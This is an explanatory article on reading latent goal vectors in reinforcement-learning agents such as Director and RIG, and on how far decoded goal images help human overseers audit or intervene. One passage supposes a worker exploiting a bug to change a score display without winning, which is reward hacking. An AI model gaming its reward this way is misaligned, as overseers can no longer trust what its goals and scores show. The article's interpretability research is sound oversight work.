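# Reading and overseeing AI goals that are stored as learned vectors

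## What a latent goal is, and what it takes to read one

A latent goal is a target that an AI agent pursues and stores only as a list of numbers. The agent's neural networks learned the code for these numbers during training, so a person can learn almost nothing by looking at them. Most agents with such goals come from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. Researchers have tried to read the goals by turning the numbers back into pictures, predicting known properties from them, working out which situations would count as success, changing the numbers to see what the agent did next, and translating them into words.

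### The parts of the agent

One example is a wheeled robot in a maze, with a forward-facing camera and no map. Some walls are coloured, and a ball lies somewhere on the floor. The robot's designers specify a reward, a number the robot receives after each action. In this case it is 1 when the robot touches the ball and 0 otherwise. The robot's policy is the function that picks the next action from the current state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

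A policy of this sort does one job, whereas a goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as a second input, so the same network can drive to the ball, to the entrance or to a blue wall. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch et al., 2020) defines a goal for such an agent as a compact representation paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal. This function, the goal reward, scores how well a state meets the current goal. Reading a goal requires both parts, because the numbers (3, 7) could stand for a place to reach, a place to avoid, or a speed and a heading, and only the goal reward determines which.

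The camera delivers thousands of pixel values per frame. An encoder is a network that compresses such an observation into a latent vector, a shorter list of numbers that represents the observation in a code the network learned for itself. A decoder does the reverse, turning a latent vector into an observation such as an image. A world model predicts how the robot's situation will change if it takes a given action. It usually predicts the next latent vector from the current one, without generating the frames in between.

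With these parts the robot can already plan. In the recipe that *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) sets out, the encoder turns the current frame into a vector $z_1$ and a photograph of the goal into a vector $z_g$. The world model $F$ predicts the latent vector in which a candidate sequence of $h$ actions would end, and the planner looks for the sequence that ends closest to the goal:

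$$a^*_{1:h} = \arg\min_{a_{1:h}} \lVert F(a_{1:h}; z_1) - z_g \rVert_1$$

The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists. The robot carries out the first few actions, takes a new frame and plans again.

This recipe fails on long routes, as the same paper explains. Prediction errors accumulate, the number of possible action sequences grows rapidly, and a planner that always tries to get closer to the goal gets stuck wherever the route first leads away from it, as it usually does in a maze. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the work between two policies. A manager periodically chooses a subgoal, and a worker chooses the actions meant to reach it. The manager learns from the task reward and the worker from the goal reward. The idea dates from the "feudal" reinforcement learning of Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton in the early 1990s.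 *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the manager in their method specifies what the worker must achieve but not how.

### Coordinates, sentences and latent vectors

The manager has to give the worker its subgoal in some format, and the simplest is a pair of coordinates. Anyone with a floor plan can read the goal (3, 7), but the robot must know its own position to act on it, and a robot with only a camera does not. Someone must also have decided in advance that only position matters. The goal space, the set of all goals the agent can set itself, then contains every spot on the floor but excludes goals such as "face the door" or "push the ball against the wall".

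A goal can also be written as a sentence. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts hierarchical policies as interpretable when their subgoals carry a description such as "Get object o". Sentences are more flexible than coordinates because they can leave details open. Colas and colleagues give the example of a goal to find a red object or a wooden one, which many different states would satisfy. But someone has to supply the vocabulary and a way of deciding whether a given sentence is true of a given camera frame.

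The third format is the latent vector, which designers adopted for practical reasons. Most earlier hierarchical agents depended on subtasks or goal spaces that people specified by hand, such as global XY coordinates. Every new task would need a new goal space, and the agent could not pursue anything the engineer had left out. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced the agent Director to avoid this dependence. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the change as learning the function that turns a state into a goal instead of writing it by hand. It also cautions that, in an early system of this type, nothing guaranteed that the learned goal space would allow the best behaviour.

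That early system, from *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), also shows how much the meaning of a latent goal depends on how the rest of the system uses it. The manager's vectors are directions in the latent space, and the worker earns reward when the agent's latent state moves in the given direction, wherever it started. Decoding such a vector as if it were a location would produce a picture of something the worker was not trying to reach. A skill vector, by contrast, selects a way of behaving and has no particular end state.

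The other attraction of latent vectors is that the agent can set goals nobody listed. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (Wang, Wang and Pajarinen, 2026) describes a planner that picks its subgoals from a finite dictionary of vectors. It works on problems such as spreading influence through a social network or routing a traveller over several days on a limited budget. Training determines what each entry in the dictionary stands for. The entries lie in a different space from the planner's states, so an entry doesn't depict any state, and there is no obvious way to show it as a picture.

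### Goals for their own sake, and goals in service of a task

The maze robot's manager chooses subgoals because they help the robot touch the ball. An agent can also set itself goals that don't serve a larger task. Colas and colleagues call such agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". Autotelic agents represent, generate and pursue their own goals, and reward themselves for reaching them. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) contrasts this with the classical arrangement, in which goals come from outside. If the designers took away the ball and the task reward, an autotelic robot would draw a goal from its goal space at the start of each episode and practise reaching it, to build up a set of skills.

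An overseer can check a subgoal against the task it is meant to serve, for example by asking whether reaching the blue wall helps with the ball. A self-set goal has no such task, so the overseer has to explain it by the rule that made the agent prefer it, perhaps one that favors novelty or the prospect of learning something. Some agents can have goals of both kinds mixed together. Director's manager, for instance, gets a small novelty bonus on top of the task reward, so it may have chosen a given subgoal for its novelty or for its use in the task.

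### Four questions about one vector

Suppose the maze robot's manager has just issued a latent goal, and a person wants to know what it is. That person could be asking any of four things:

1. What does the goal look like when a decoder turns it into an observation?
2. Which states count as reaching it?
3. What does the agent do when it receives it?
4. Why did the agent choose it?

The questions about success and behaviour follow from the definition Colas and colleagues use. They say the goal reward and the goal-conditioned policy each give a goal meaning. The reward specifies what the world is like once the agent has achieved the goal, and the policy determines what the agent does to get there. The other two questions arise from the decoder and the manager.

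The decoded picture of a goal, the states that earn its reward and the worker's behaviour can differ even in a small maze. Suppose the decoder produces a close-up picture of a blue wall. The maze has two blue walls, one at the north end and one at the south, and the encoder gives nearly the same vector for both, so the goal reward is high in front of either. The reward may also depend on something a still picture can't show. Hafner and colleagues point out that goal vectors in their agent can contain velocities, and a robot with such goals might score better rolling towards the wall than parked in front of it. The worker trained mostly in the north half of the maze. It heads for the north wall wherever it starts, but from the far south it usually gets stuck in a corner.

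The ball is the reason for the goal, even though none of this involves it. The ball lies just in front of the north wall, and the manager has learned that a worker heading for that wall will run into the ball. Something similar happened in one of Director's mazes, where the manager targeted the wall behind the reward object, which got the robot to step onto the object.

Which answer a person needs depends on what they want to predict. People repairing the north corridor need to know where the worker will drive. Someone about to move the ball needs to know why the manager chose the wall, because moving the ball removes the reason for that goal without changing the decoded picture, the goal reward or the worker's habits.

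A latent goal may also match no state at all. A vector that blends the blue wall with the view from the entrance may decode into a plausible picture of a place that does not exist. A goal is feasible if it describes at least one state the agent can reach from where it is, but a decoder will return an image whether or not the goal is feasible. Engineers can examine the goal reward and the worker more easily, because they can compute the reward for any state they have recorded and run the worker in a simulator. It is harder to find out why the manager chose a goal, since the reason lies in its weights and training history. The most direct test is to change the circumstances and see whether the choice changes.

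### Attitude and content

In a planner of the kind described above, the encoder's vector for the current frame, the world model's predicted vector and the encoded goal are all lists of numbers in the same code. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) writes them as $z_t$, $\hat{z}$ and $z_g$, and scores a plan by comparing a predicted vector with the goal. If the robot also stores old vectors, the one for "in front of the blue wall" could be a memory from a minute ago, a forecast or a goal, and the numbers may be identical in all three cases. The vector is a goal because it is in the part of the system from which the worker or the planner takes its target.

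In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that to understand an AI system, one must identify its propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude is an attitude, such as belief or desire, towards a content, such as "it is hot outside". Knowing the content alone is not enough, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough either, since "kill" and "humans" both occur in "Don't kill humans".

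Chalmers's notion of a propositional attitude can apply to latent vectors even though they are not sentences, because he extends it to contents in the form of a map or a picture and does not require a mind. A thermostat qualifies because it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70.

In an agent with a manager and a worker, the designers have built an input for goals, so they know that whatever arrives there has the role of a goal, and they only have to read its content. Klissarov and colleagues note that a hierarchical agent may instead be a single network whose goals are implicit in its parameters. An overseer of such an agent would first have to find the goal and establish that it is one.

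Chalmers's main proposal is thought logging, in which a separate system takes the facts about an AI's computation and produces a running list of the AI's attitudes. In his small example of a chess player, the log records the goal of winning, a judgement (held with probability 0.8) that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. He would add "reason logging", which links each entry to the earlier ones that led to it. Such a log for the maze robot would connect the blue wall to the ball and so show why the manager chose it. Chalmers acknowledges that no broad and reliable technique for producing such logs exists, and that some contents may need a new notation because no sentence expresses them.

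Existing techniques draw on two ideas about what makes an internal state stand for something. One is information, meaning that the state stands for whatever it reliably varies with. The other is use, meaning that it stands for whatever it steers behaviour towards. A probe, a small model trained to predict a named property from a network's internal vectors, tests for information. An intervention tests for use by deliberately changing an internal vector to see whether behaviour changes as the reading predicts. The two tests work best together. In a study Chalmers describes, researchers trained probes to recover the state of the board from the activity of a network that played the board game Othello. They then altered the activity so that a black tile read as white, and the network's moves changed to suit a white tile.

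Goals are harder to probe for. A person can train a probe for "there is a blue wall in view" by labeling some camera frames, but to train one for "the robot is aiming at a blue wall", they must already know what the robot is aiming at. For this reason, Chalmers doubts that probing extends to goals in any obvious way. If an agent's goals share a code with its observations, one can partly avoid this problem by training the probe on observed states and applying it to the goal vector. This assumes that the manager's vectors resemble those the encoder produces, which someone has to check.

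Klissarov and colleagues still list interpretable subgoals among the opportunities for research on methods that pick subgoals out of recorded data, because these methods give little insight into why particular states become subgoals or how those subgoals steer the policy. Elsewhere in the same overview, they credit Director with interpretability because its world model can decode goals into images. An image shows what a goal looks like, but it does not alone explain why that state became a goal or how the goal steers the policy.

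## Director: subgoals turned back into pictures

Director has an image decoder because its world model learns partly by reconstructing the frames its camera recorded. Hafner and colleagues used this decoder to turn the goals that the manager sets for the worker into images, and they call the agent interpretable on that basis. Judging this claim requires tracing a goal through the agent.

### From a code to a picture

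In one of its test tasks, Director moves a simulated four-legged robot through a maze by setting the torques in the robot's joints. It receives 64-by-64-pixel colour images from the robot's first-person camera and readings from its joints, but no map or coordinates.

The world model consists of four networks that train together. The first combines the latest frame with the previous state and action to produce the current state, a vector of 1,024 numbers. The second predicts the next state without seeing the next frame. The third, the image decoder, redraws the frame from the state, and the fourth predicts the reward. Training therefore favours states that contain enough information to redraw the frame and predict the reward, and that are easy to predict from the previous state.

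The manager could output 1,024 numbers as its goal, but it would then have to search an enormous space by trial and error. To avoid this, Hafner and colleagues added a goal autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses states into short codes and expands codes back into states. The encoder describes a state by making eight choices with eight options each, which gives $8^8 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible codes. The meanings of the choices and options are learned in training, not assigned by people. A single list with one entry per goal would have needed roughly as many entries as the environment has distinct states, and the manager could not have applied what it learned about one entry to any other.

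The goal autoencoder learns by minimising

$$\lVert \mathrm{dec}(z) - s \rVert^2 + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left[\mathrm{enc}(z \mid s)\,\Vert\, p(z)\right]$$

where $s$ is a state and $z$ is the code the encoder gives it. The left-hand term is small when the decoder recovers the state from its code. The KL term measures how far the encoder's choices stray from $p(z)$, a distribution in which every code is equally likely, so it pushes the encoder to make use of all the codes. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. The states come from the replay buffer, which stores the agent's past experience.

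On Director's code page, Hafner and colleagues write that the autoencoder helps the manager choose "realistic goals". Realistic here means similar to something the agent has encountered. Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2025) point out in *Multi-Resolution Skills for HRL Agents* that the autoencoder's training does not ensure that the worker can reach such a goal from its current state.

The autoencoder also makes the goals readable. Hafner and colleagues trained a version of Director without it, in which the manager picked the 1,024 numbers directly. This version did surprisingly well in some environments and failed in those with sparser rewards. Its goals decoded into images that nobody could interpret. So an agent can solve a task with goals that its image decoder cannot turn into readable pictures. Director avoids this by limiting the manager to codes learned from real experience. Its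 designers added this limit to make goals easier for the manager to choose, and the readable pictures were a side benefit.

Suppose the robot is at step 40 of an episode. The manager picks a goal every eight steps, so it now takes the current state and outputs eight choices, say 3-1-7-2-2-8-5-4. The goal decoder expands these into a vector $g$ of 1,024 numbers, in the same space as the robot's states. The worker receives $g$ and the current state, and sends torques to the joints until the manager picks a new goal at step 48. None of these steps produces an image, so someone who wants to see the goal has to run $g$ through the world model's image decoder, which might return a view of a purple wall.

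The worker never sees the decoded picture of its goal. If an engineer replaced the image decoder of a fully trained Director with one that painted every goal grey, the robot would walk exactly as before. The decoder does influence the worker indirectly, because training the system to redraw frames helped determine what the state vectors contain. But training corrects the decoder only when it misdraws a frame that the camera recorded, so a misdrawn goal goes uncorrected because there is no recorded frame to compare it with.

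*Hieros* (2023) describes a later agent that kept this arrangement. It has a stack of policies, each with its own world model and subgoal autoencoder, and a person can decode the subgoals at every level into images of the game.

### What counts as close to the goal

The worker earns reward only for bringing the agent's state close to $g$, so Director needs a definition of closeness between two vectors of 1,024 numbers, and Hafner and colleagues chose one they call the max-cosine reward:

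$$r = \frac{g}{m} \cdot \frac{s}{m}, \qquad m = \max(\lVert g \rVert, \lVert s \rVert)$$

Here $s$ is the state the agent has just reached. The dot means multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and adding the results, and $\lVert g \rVert$ is the length of $g$, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

Ordinary cosine similarity divides each vector by its own length, so it compares only directions. Hafner and colleagues rejected it because it would encourage the worker to keep the state near the origin, where a small movement can point it toward any goal. Director instead divides both vectors by the longer of the two lengths, so the worker gets the full reward of 1 only if the state matches the goal in length as well as direction.

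For example, let the goal be $g = (3, 4, 0)$, which has length 5. For the state $(3, 4, 1)$, the products add up to $9 + 16 + 0 = 25$. The reward is this sum divided by the squared length of the longer vector. Here that is the state, with a squared length of 26, so the reward is $25/26$, or about 0.96. For the state $(2, 4, 0)$, the products add up to $6 + 16 + 0 = 22$. The goal is now the longer vector, with a squared length of 25, so the reward is $22/25 = 0.88$. Both states are a distance of 1 from the goal, but the worker gets a higher reward for the first.

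| State | Distance from $g = (3, 4, 0)$ | Max-cosine reward |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | 0 | 1.00 |
| (3, 4, 1) | 1 | 0.96 |
| (2, 4, 0) | 1 | 0.88 |
| (2, 4, 2) | 2.24 | 0.88 |
| (3.8, 3.4, 0) | 1 | 0.96 |

The goal's third number is zero, so the state's third number adds nothing to the sum of products. It affects the reward only when the state is longer than the goal, by adding to the state's length. That is why $(2, 4, 0)$ and $(2, 4, 2)$ earn the same reward even though the second is more than twice as far from the goal.

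Hafner and colleagues compared this reward with three alternatives. Two also added up products but left out the correction for long states, so they encouraged the worker to overshoot the goal. The third was the negative of the plain distance between state and goal, so closer states scored higher. Director learned well with all the product-based rewards and substantially worse with plain distance. Hafner and colleagues suggest this is because a zero in the goal lets a product-based reward disregard that dimension of the state, whereas plain distance still penalises the state for differing from zero there. In the example, plain distance penalises a third number of 1 as heavily as an equal error in the first.

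They offer this as a hypothesis. The comparison shows that plain distance works worse, but not that the manager's goals contain useful zeros. Zeros also aren't the only way a goal can leave room for variation. In the last row of the table, the state $(3.8, 3.4, 0)$ differs from the goal in both of the nonzero numbers and still earns 0.96, the same as $(3, 4, 1)$. Any small change at right angles to the goal vector lowers the reward only slightly. Changes to numbers that the goal sets to zero are always at right angles to it, but so are many combined changes to the other numbers. Searching a goal vector for zeros would therefore reveal only some of what the goal leaves open.

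The decoded picture doesn't show what the goal leaves open either. Suppose the third number stood for the brightness of the floor, and zero meant a dark floor. (In a real network, single numbers rarely have such a tidy meaning.) With a goal of $(3, 4, 0)$, a bright floor would then matter fairly little. But the image decoder has to give every pixel a colour, so it would paint the floor dark, and a viewer couldn't tell whether the dark floor was part of the goal or filler.

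An engineer can learn more about a goal by scoring the states in Director's replay buffer against it and looking at the highest-scoring frames. If those frames show the same purple wall from many distances, over floors of every brightness, then the goal depends on the wall and not the floor. Hafner and colleagues also propose that future agents attach a mask to each goal, so that the manager sets targets only for the parts of the state that are currently relevant. An overseer could then use the mask to see which parts of the goal the worker has to match.

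### The tasks and the decoded goals

In the maze, the robot earns reward only while it touches an object at a fixed location, and an episode lasts 3,000 steps. The walls have different colours to help the robot work out where it is. Hafner and colleagues built four mazes of increasing size and compared Director with two agents that have a world model but no hierarchy. Dreamer, which maximises the task reward, learned to solve only the smallest maze. Plan2Explore, which also seeks out situations that its world model can't predict well, moved so chaotically that it often flipped the robot over. Director learned to reach the object reliably in all four mazes.

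Another set of tasks, Visual Pin Pad, removes the difficulty of walking. The agent moves a black square around a flat screen and earns 10 points for stepping on all the coloured pads in the right order, with no reward along the way. Director found the order with three, four, five and six pads. Dreamer sometimes found it with three, and Plan2Explore struggled with five and failed completely with six.

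Director also learned a wide range of standard tasks, including Atari games and simulated walking, with a single set of settings. When Hafner and colleagues gave the worker the task reward as well as the goal reward, Director matched Dreamer, and its median score relative to human players across 55 Atari games was higher than Dreamer's.

In the standard version of Director, the worker never receives any task reward, so the task can affect what it does only through the manager's goals. If such an agent gets through a maze, the goal vectors must be steering it. The older FeUdal Networks agent provides weaker evidence that goals steer behaviour, because its worker also received the task reward and could have learned the task without relying much on its goals. The version of Director that matches Dreamer performs better than the standard one, but its goals may explain less of its behaviour for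 the same reason.

In the medium-sized maze, the decoded goals form a sensible route, first to a purple wall in the middle of the maze, then to the reward object, and finally to the brown wall behind it. The manager chose more intermediate goals early in training and needed fewer later, when the worker could reach goals that were further away. The pictures therefore show the route in less detail as the agent improves.

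In one task from DMLab, a collection of 3D environments, collecting an object triggers a short animation and teleports the agent to a new random place. The decoded goals show this animation. The manager set the screen that appears after success as the goal, and the worker navigated to the object on its own.

Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game in the style of Minecraft, with an inventory display at the bottom of the screen. The manager's decoded goals showed an inventory with more wood, then a pickaxe and a sword, and the worker collected the wood and built the tools. The goals also showed a cave, where the agent could find stone, and at nightfall a small cave or island where it could hide from monsters. They generally specified the surroundings less than the inventory.

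For Walker, a simulated two-legged figure that has to walk, the decoded goals show the figure leaning forward with both feet off the ground, while the floor pattern shifts from one goal to the next. The worker determines the leg movements. In Pong, the decoded goals show a higher number on the score display, which the worker achieves by beating its opponent. Hafner and colleagues found that the manager often leaves the details to the worker in this way when a task is easy for the worker to learn.

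The pictures vary a lot in how much they would help an overseer. The maze goals narrow down where the robot will go next. The Pong goal adds almost nothing, because anyone would guess that an agent playing Pong is after points, and the picture doesn't show how the agent will play. The picture could also match unintended behaviour, such as the worker using a bug to change the score display without winning a rally. In the maze, a similar problem would arise only if a second wall looked the same. Hafner and colleagues say people will have to deal with reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designers didn't intend, once hierarchical agents are more powerful.

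### Speed and wall textures

Director's goal vectors get velocities, which a still image can't show, from the world model. On the podcast TalkRL, Hafner explained that his world models gather information over time into Markovian states, which contain everything the agent needs to predict what comes next without looking back at earlier frames. For a walking figure, this includes its speed. Since Director's goals are vectors of the same kind, Hafner and colleagues think it likely that the Walker manager sets goals that include a high forward speed as well as the leaning pose.

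If so, the picture leaves out the part of the goal that matters most for walking. A figure that held the pose while falling over on the spot would match the picture but presumably not the goal. Hafner and colleagues didn't measure whether the goal includes speed. They inferred it from the kind of vector involved and from the task. An engineer could check with a probe, since the simulator records the figure's true speed at every step. The result would need careful interpretation, because the goals come from the goal decoder and only approximate the recorded states. The engineer could also change the speed in the goal vector and see whether the figure speeds up or slows down.

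Other pictures include details that the worker doesn't try to match. In a different DMLab task, the agent has to collect good objects and avoid bad ones. The manager steered the worker with goals that showed the good objects along with walls of particular textures. The worker reached the objects whatever the textures around them were, though someone who took the pictures literally might have expected it to look for a room with those walls. Hafner and colleagues conclude that the worker had learned to focus on the parts of a goal it could achieve and not be distracted by the rest.

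Part of the reason may be that the state vector contains little information about textures. Hafner said on the same podcast that in complex 3D environments the world model should abstract away such details because this helps it generalise, whereas in an Atari game individual pixels can matter. If the vector contains little texture information, the image decoder still has to give the walls some texture, so it will generate a plausible one.

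The maze, Walker and DMLab pictures all came from the same procedure, and nothing in an image marks a detail as essential or incidental. Viewers have to judge that from what they know about the task and the worker. For the DMLab goals, they could check their judgement by watching the agent, since the textures in the goal visibly differ from those in the room. They have no such check for the speed missing from the Walker goals, because nothing in the image shows that it was left out.

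The manager replaces the worker's goal every eight steps, but it can choose goals that take much longer to reach, and often picks the most distant ones the worker can achieve. The worker usually doesn't have time to reach a goal before it is replaced. Even if the worker is heading straight for the goal, the camera frame eight steps later will often look quite different from the decoded picture. Anyone scoring the accuracy of the pictures therefore needs to measure whether the agent is getting closer to the goal, rather than whether it arrives.

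### Why the manager picked this goal

Hafner and colleagues gave the manager its bonus for reaching unfamiliar states because the worker could otherwise prefer to go back to the common states on which it has trained the most. To measure how unfamiliar a state is, Director runs it through the goal autoencoder and checks how much gets lost:

$$r^{\text{expl}} = \lVert \mathrm{dec}(z) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

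Here $z$ is the encoder's code for the new state $s_{t+1}$. The autoencoder trains on the agent's past experience, so it reconstructs common states well and rare ones badly. When the robot first enters a corridor, the reconstruction is poor and the bonus is high. The bonus shrinks as the corridor becomes familiar.

Director rescales the task reward and the exploration bonus to comparable sizes and gives them weights of 1.0 and 0.1. But in a maze where the robot has never touched the reward object, there is practically no task reward, so the manager learns almost entirely from the bonus and chooses goals for exploration. Later it may choose the same goals because they lead to the reward, and the pictures would look the same.

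Director did not learn the maze successfully without a bonus for the manager. Giving a bonus to the worker made things worse because it led to chaotic leg movements. Director did fine without any bonus in the standard tasks, which usually don't require long-term planning.

The manager earns the bonus for the states the agent passes through, whether or not they resemble the goal, and often they will not. Every goal comes from the goal decoder, but the states that earn the bonus are the ones this decoder reconstructs badly, so the manager cannot easily set an unfamiliar state as the goal. It can instead pick a goal that the decoder can produce and that happens to take the worker through unfamiliar places. A decoded picture of a well-known yellow wall could therefore mean that the reward object is near the wall, or that the robot has never been down the corridor that leads there.

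Even for the task reward, the picture may be a poor guide to why the manager chose a goal. Hafner and colleagues list as a limitation that the manager treats its codes as a black box, without any information that they correspond to states. It learns which codes lead to reward, and a code can do so because of what the worker does on the way to the goal. The paper's decoded goals for a simulated humanoid show an upright body stretched out with open arms. When the worker tries to match this pose, the humanoid makes energetic jumps that move it forward, as the task requires. Nothing in the task rewards open arms, so describing the goal as "stand with open arms" would fit the picture but miss why the manager chose it.

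Director's other parts could partly fill this gap. It estimates future task reward and future exploration bonus separately, and its world model can simulate what the worker would do with a given goal. An engineer could simulate the next few dozen steps, add up each predicted quantity, and see which contributes more to the goal's estimated value. This would separate goals the manager chose for exploration from those it chose for the task. It would not explain why the yellow wall leads to reward, and it would only be as accurate as the world model.

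### What the pictures offer an overseer

In their statement on societal impact, Hafner and colleagues say that Director does not attempt to address safety problems directly, but that decoding its goals provides "some transparency to the decisions the agent is making". They suggest that this may allow people to audit failures afterwards. It may also allow intervention in some situations, if a human or an automated observer can monitor the goals.

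Hafner and colleagues conclude that Director chooses meaningful goals that are appropriate for the task, based on videos and decoded goals from individual episodes in eight environments. This is their own interpretation, made knowing the task and seeing what the agent did next. It is easy to recognise a goal as a request for a pickaxe when the agent goes on to make one. They did not test whether other people could use the pictures to predict the agent's behaviour, and they marked the questions about human subjects in the paper's checklist as not applicable. The episodes they describe are also mostly successes, whereas an audit would start from an episode in which something went wrong.

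In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) ran a test of roughly this kind on agents based on DreamerV3, a successor to the agent on which Hafner and colleagues built Director. They trained the agents to make coffee in a modified version of Crafter, using recipes with odd ingredients such as lava so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. They then changed the environment, for example by moving or removing an object, and recorded how the agents went wrong.

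The researchers randomly divided 70 people into two groups. Everyone saw a video of the failure and four snapshots from it. To identify what the researchers had changed, participants picked one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. One group also saw a generated image next to each snapshot, showing what the world would have had to look like for the agent to take the right action. This group answered correctly 64.86% of the time, compared with 26.52% for the group without the images. Random guessing would be correct about 6% of the time. The generated images helped least when the researchers had removed an object that the recipe didn't need, where 27.03% of the people who saw the images found the cause, compared with 3.03% of those who didn't.

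This is good evidence that images from a world model can help non-experts diagnose a failure, which gives some support to auditing Director after the fact. But Singh and colleagues trained an extra network to produce the images by working backwards from the action the agent should have taken, so the images did not show the agent's own goals. They also made the agents brittle on purpose, and their four snapshots always included the moment when the agent left the best route. An auditor of a real failure would first have to find that moment. Participants who saw the generated images also reported more trust in the agent, although they had just watched it fail four times. An overseer who sees decoded goals might likewise come to trust an agent more than its behaviour justifies.

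An observer may be able to intervene in time, because the manager sets each goal before the worker acts on it, and the goal is often far enough away to give some warning. The goal vector also controls what the worker does, so an observer who objects to a goal could replace it and expect the robot to change course. But the observer would have to work quickly, since an episode in the maze contains 375 goals, and would have to know which pictures to object to. A goal that shows the purple wall looks harmless even if the worker will trample something on the way there.

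A fairly simple study could test whether people can use Director's pictures in this way. Researchers could stop recorded episodes at random points, including some episodes in which the agent later fails, and show some participants the camera frame and others both the frame and the decoded goal. Both groups would predict where the robot will be fifty steps later. The researchers could also swap in a goal from another episode, let the agent continue from the same point, and check whether the participants' predictions change in the same direction as the robot's path.

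## Goals sampled from an image model, and pictures of states that cannot occur

Director's manager learns which goals lead to reward. Four years earlier, *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) described reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG), in which the agent has no manager and draws its goals at random. A robot arm with a camera practises on goals it sets itself, and afterwards a person gives it a photograph of the result they want. The practice goals don't serve any particular task, so there is little to find out about why the agent chose one of them. It is harder to say what such a goal represents and whether the robot could ever achieve it.

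### How RIG draws a goal

The robot first moves at random while its camera records images, 10,000 of them in most of the simulated tasks. These images train a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder and decoder pair in which the encoder gives each image a range of latent vectors, with a mean and a spread for every number. Training picks a vector $z$ from that range, decodes it, and adjusts both networks to maximise

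$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid s)}\left[\log p(s \mid z)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left[q(z \mid s)\,\Vert\, p(z)\right]$$

where $s$ is the image, $q(z \mid s)$ is the encoder's range and $p(s \mid z)$ is the probability the decoder gives to the image's actual pixels. As in Director's goal autoencoder, one term favours accurate redrawing and the KL term keeps the encoder's output close to a prior $p(z)$, here a bell curve around zero for each latent number. All the images then have to share one region of the latent space, and a vector picked at random from that region usually decodes into something that resembles a camera image.

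RIG uses this to invent goals. The encoded images never match the prior exactly, so RIG fits a new bell curve to each latent number across the recorded images. It then draws one value from each curve and gives the resulting vector $z_g$ to the policy as its goal. The goal reward is the negative distance between the goal and the encoding $z$ of the current frame:

$$r = -\lVert z - z_g \rVert$$

Suppose the latent vector had only two numbers, one for the position of the arm and one for that of a puck on the table. For the state $(0.2, 1.0)$ and the goal $(0.8, 0.2)$, the distance is 1 and the reward is $-1$. If the arm moves into place and the puck stays where it was, the state becomes $(0.8, 1.0)$ and the reward rises to $-0.8$. The robot therefore gets a higher reward for achieving part of the goal.

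RIG draws the two numbers independently, so it can combine an arm position and a puck position that never occurred together, such as both at the same spot on the table. The decoder would still return an image, perhaps with the arm and the puck blurred into each other.

As with Director, the robot never needs that image. Nair and colleagues decoded sampled goals only for a comparison, in which they rewarded the robot for matching the decoded picture pixel by pixel. A person looking at the picture could then see exactly what earned reward, but the robot learned more slowly than it did with the latent distance, because two similar arrangements of objects can differ in many pixels.

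RIG also relabels its experience to learn more from each movement. It takes a recorded step, replaces the goal the robot was pursuing with another, and recomputes the reward. Half of the replacement goals come from the VAE and half from frames the camera recorded later in the same episode.

With a real robot arm, RIG pushed a puck to an average of 4.5 cm from its target over 15 trials. Hindsight experience replay, an earlier method that worked directly on pixels, left it 14.9 cm away. But people had set these test goals by showing the robot images of real arrangements, which it could achieve. The result shows that practice on sampled goals was useful, but not how many of those goals were feasible.

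### Closed doors and red pucks

*Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) examined the goals that RIG's image model proposed in three simulated tasks. In the samples for a door-opening task, the door was always closed. In a ball-pickup task the ball was always in the same place, and in a pushing task the puck was often still at its starting point. Random movements rarely open a door, so the VAE's training data contained few images of open doors, and the VAE rarely generated one as a goal. It took a whole set of samples to reveal that the robot was not practising the skill its designers wanted, because a single picture of a closed door would have looked normal.

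One might try to fix this by drawing goals evenly from all possible images, but almost every array of pixels is noise, and nobody can list the valid ones in advance. Skew-Fit instead gives rare states more weight when it retrains the image model. If the current model assigns a state the probability $q(s)$, the state gets the weight

$$w(s) = q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

With $\alpha = -1$, a state to which the model assigns a tenth of the probability gets ten times the weight. The robot practises on goals from the retrained model, records new states and repeats the process. With plain RIG, the robot began to open a real door only after five hours. With Skew-Fit, it opened the door occasionally after three hours and eventually succeeded 95% of the time.

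Pong and colleagues prove that the goals spread out evenly over all valid states under certain conditions, one of which is that the states the robot ends up in are at least as varied as its goals. Without this condition, they note, a policy could ignore its goals and stay in a single state, however diverse and realistic the goals were. A varied set of decoded goals is therefore evidence about the goals an agent sets itself, but only weak evidence about its behavior.

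RIG also assumes that the robot can reach every recorded state at any time. In *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2019) tested RIG where this is false, by giving a simulated arm a puck of a random colour in each episode. The image model was trained on pucks of every colour, so it could generate a goal with a red puck when only a blue one was on the table. Plain RIG never improved on the random policy it started with. *What Can I Do Here?* (2021), a later paper on robots that imagine goals, accordingly describes RIG as a method for learning in a single environment.

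Their remedy splits the latent vector in two. One part encodes the first frame of the episode with no limit on how much information it carries, so it ends up holding what stays fixed, such as the puck's colour. A penalty limits the information in the other part, which ends up holding what changes, such as the puck's position. The robot draws a new value only for the changing part and keeps the fixed part from the current scene, so the goal shows the blue puck somewhere else on the table. With this change, the robot did nearly as well as one with direct access to the true positions.

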